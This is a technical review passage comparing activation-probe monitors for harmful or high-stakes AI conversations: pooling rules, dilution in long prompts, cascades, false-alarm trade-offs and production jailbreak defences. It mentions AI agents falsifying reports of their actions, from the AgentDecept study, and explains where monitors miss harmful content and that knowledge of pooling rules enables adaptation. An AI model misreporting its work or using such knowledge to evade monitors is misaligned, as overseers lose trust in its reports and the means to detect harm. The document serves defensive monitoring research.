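McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six rules. In the table, sₜ is the score of token t, xₜ its activations and n the number of tokens. The last two columns show each rule's result for a conversation in which ten adjacent tokens near the middle score 5 and all others score 0.

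| Rule | Pooled score | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σsₜ / n | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Maximum | max sₜ | 5 | 5 |
| Last token | sₙ | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax-weighted | Σwₜsₜ / Σwₜ, with wₜ = exp(sₜ/φ) | 3.0 | 0.007 |
| Attention | Σwₜsₜ / Σwₜ, with wₜ = exp(qᵀxₜ) | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Largest mean of T adjacent scores | 5 | 5 |

The softmax-weighted rule gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. Lowering its temperature φ increases the difference in weight, moving the result from near the mean toward the maximum. The table uses φ = 1. The attention rule learns a separate vector q to set the weights, so a token can get a large weight without looking harmful itself. For this rule, the table assumes that each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one.

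Both weighted rules stay fairly close to the maximum in the shorter conversation but fall almost to zero in the longer one, because its million small weights add up to far more than ten large ones.

The maximum avoids this dilution, but every additional token gives a clean conversation another chance to cross the threshold. A rolling mean reduces that risk. With a window of ten tokens (T = 10), one stray token that scores 5 raises the window's mean by only 0.5, while a ten-token harmful passage keeps its full score.

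### Stakes that depend on the whole conversation

McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B, using synthetic examples from GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets.

The attention, softmax and mean rules did best, with little difference between them. The last-token rule consistently did badly. The two maximum rules did worse than the leading three, except on one medical dataset, where they did nearly as well. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the context of the whole conversation, and only the three leading rules use every token. A maximum depends on the most alarming word or short passage, which may have been enough in the medical dataset.

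Some hand-written prompts show the weaknesses of the attention rule. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It also gave lower scores to dangerous requests inside harmless ones, such as a request for a Barcelona itinerary followed by instructions for harassing people in the street. These lower scores are the kind of dilution that the table predicts, although the text here is very short.

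### Harm in a short passage

Dilution was a much bigger problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read one layer in the middle of the model. The team trained most of them only on short prompts, because training on very long ones takes far more computation.

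For the long tests, the researchers combined a request with whole code repositories into prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They set the thresholds on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The table converts their miss rates to detection rates.

| Probe | Rule for pooling tokens | Short attacks detected | Long attacks detected | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
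|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean | 86.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Linear | Maximum of a moving average | 88.6% | 98.3% | 13.6% |
| Attention | Attention | 90.0% | 12.1% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Maximum, substituted after training | 91.7% | 100% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax | Maximum | 84.7% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | Maximum of attention averages over ten tokens | 91.4% | 97.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | Attention | 90.6% | 98.7% | 1.2% |

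The mean and attention rules detect most short attacks but miss nearly all the long ones. The maximum rules detect nearly all the long attacks, but several raise too many false alarms on long ordinary prompts. This is predictable when a maximum's threshold is set on short text. A separate threshold for long prompts would reduce these false alarms but miss more attacks.

Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling attention probe for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average in every ten-token window and takes the largest. Its false-alarm rate is 0.7% on short ordinary prompts and 1.2% on long ones. The rate on long prompts would be about 47% if each were equivalent to 90 independent short ones, so most of the added code apparently scores well below the threshold.

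They also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs, and both designs they picked for testing used something like a maximum. This is weaker support for maximum rules than it seems, because the search didn't count false alarms on long ordinary prompts, where those rules do worst.

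The last row of the table shows that an attention probe can handle long prompts if it is trained on them. But training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive, and the rolling probe did about as well without it.

### Why the two teams disagree

A signal can be sparse or diffuse across tokens, just as it can across components. In McKenzie and colleagues' task, evidence about the stakes can come from anywhere in the conversation, so pooling rules that use every token do well. In the long Gemini prompts, all the evidence is in one request, and nearly everything else is noise.

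Length probably explains part of the disagreement too. McKenzie and colleagues' conversations had at most 4,000 tokens, so even a fairly short passage could affect the average. Kramár and colleagues also found that attention probes did very well on public datasets where the test data resembled the training data. The two studies differ in both input length and the kind of harm, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes.

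The Gemini tests include a case between these extremes, in which conversations begin innocently and become openly malicious over several turns. The rolling probe detected 74% of them and the attention probe 64%. But the rolling probe also raised false alarms on 11.5% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 3.3% for the attention probe, so neither is clearly better. These conversations are a poor test of detecting a signal spread across many tokens, because the malicious request eventually appears in plain words.

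### A maximum over time and a sum over layers

Anthropic's probe has to make a decision while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for blocking jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe scores every token, smooths the scores with a moving average, and flags the conversation as soon as the average crosses a threshold. This is equivalent to comparing the maximum of the moving average over the whole conversation with the threshold. The rule is the second in the Gemini table, and Kramár and colleagues credit it to an earlier Anthropic post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

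Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation. Suppose a harmful conversation and a harmless one begin with the same innocent paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at each token by exp(z/τ), where z is the smoothed score and τ is a temperature set to 1. The innocent opening gets little weight because its scores are low. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one such alarm would block the answer.

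During training, the scores are smoothed by averaging over a window of 16 tokens. Much shorter and much longer windows did worse. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it further.

The probe handles layers differently. Like He and colleagues' weapons probe, it applies a single linear classifier to the joined activations of all L layers at a token. Splitting the classifier's weights by layer gives

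wᵀx = w₁ᵀx₁ + w₂ᵀx₂ + … + w_Lᵀx_L

where x₁ to x_L are now the activations of the separate layers. The probe therefore computes a linear score for each layer and adds them up, with weights that it learns jointly. So it pools layers with a learned sum and tokens with a maximum. This seems a sensible combination for transformers, because a signal that enters the residual stream usually persists through later layers, while a harmful passage may take up only a small part of the text.

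With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations from a public collection, the probe that used every layer let about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 attempted jailbreaks succeed. Probes that used fewer layers did consistently worse.

### A high AUROC and a weak alarm

A monitor that blocks answers needs a very low false-alarm rate, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that it will detect much at that rate. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. AI agents worked on tasks in simulated applications, such as email and shopping, and the researchers checked whether the agents' reports matched what they had done. One probe looked for falsification, meaning explicit claims that the record contradicts. To get activations, the researchers fed transcripts of Gemini's runs to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model. Each run's score was its highest token score at one layer.

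The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with falsification and 295 without. Its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold:

| False-alarm rate per neutral turn | Falsifying runs detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of harmful runs at a low false-alarm rate. An AUROC of 0.979 means that, on average, 2.1% of clean runs score higher than a given harmful run. If the same 2.1% of clean runs outscored every harmful run, an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect none of the harmful runs. If instead 90% of harmful runs outscored every clean run, and 21% of clean runs outscored each of the remaining harmful runs, the AUROC would still be 0.979, but an alarm with the same false-alarm rate would detect at least 90% of harmful runs.

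In practice, the AgentDecept alarm would produce more false alarms than the table suggests, because Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per turn and detections per run. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If the turns were independent, an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would go off in about 15% of harmless 16-turn runs. Correlation between turns would probably lower the per-run rate, but most likely not to 1%. The detection rates are also imprecise because there are only 37 positive runs. The standard error of the 56.8% figure is about 8 percentage points.

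McKenzie and colleagues found a similar gap in a larger test. Their probes had average AUROCs above 0.91, but the best one detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best language-model monitor they tested detected 55%. They conclude that neither their probes nor most of the alternatives could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

### Using a second monitor

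Harmful conversations are rare enough that even a 1% false-alarm rate can make nearly every alarm false, so developers often use a cascade. A probe checks all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a slower, more accurate monitor, usually another language model. A false alarm from the probe then leads to extra computation instead of a refusal, so the probe can have a much looser threshold. But harmful conversations that the probe scores as clean never reach the second monitor, so the probe needs a high detection rate at that threshold. Its detection rate at 5% false alarms may therefore matter more than at 0.1%.

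McKenzie and colleagues scored conversations with one monitor, sent those closest to the median score to a language model, and averaged the two scores. A cascade that sent 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as running that model on all of them. But half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was near the boundary between the classes. In real traffic, nearly all conversations are harmless, so those near the median are clearly harmless too. The same method would send them to the language model and leave the most suspicious conversations without a second check.

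Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead. They clear requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flag those above the upper one, and send the rest to a language model prompted to classify them. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

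These findings informed the probes Google now uses in public versions of Gemini, though Google may not run the selected probe or use the same thresholds.

### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues give more detail about the system they built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The linear probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score for these conversations is

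0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system thus keeps the probe's evidence after the second monitor has run. In tests on an earlier model, combining a probe with a classifier of this size worked much better than either alone. It also worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than those of the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the test data, but this probably had little effect on the result, since equal weights did almost as well.

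From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or about one in every 110 that the probe sent to the second stage. It used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on all traffic, and the second stage accounted for most of that use.

People hired to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. An earlier cascade without a probe had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is weak evidence of improvement. The new system also uses one-eighth of the earlier cascade's computation, which is a much clearer improvement.

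Anthropic also monitors its models with newer tools that translate internal activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. According to the post, the company wants to improve them because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so monitors that read only text may miss more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

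### What the production reports leave out

Neither company's report compares different ways of combining layers. Cunningham and colleagues vary the number of layers but always combine them with one learned sum. Their results show that reading all the layers helps, but a mean of separately trained layer probes might have done as well. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, such a mean did nearly as well on most of the models. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer and list as a limitation that they did not compare this with all-layer probes.

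Either company could fill this gap by comparing a mean, Fisher's sum and a maximum in the same way as for attention heads. The comparison would also include the learned sum and use the same token rule throughout.

The reports also can't give a detection rate for real traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the monitors miss. The refusal rate comes from live conversations, but the detection results come from test prompts and paid attackers, whose methods may differ from those of real offenders. An operator could estimate the number missed by running the second monitor on a random sample of the conversations the probe cleared. But if one cleared conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a sample of 100,000 would contain only one harmful conversation on average, and the second monitor might miss it too.

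Companies have a reason to withhold some details, since anyone who knows a monitor's pooling rule may adapt to it.
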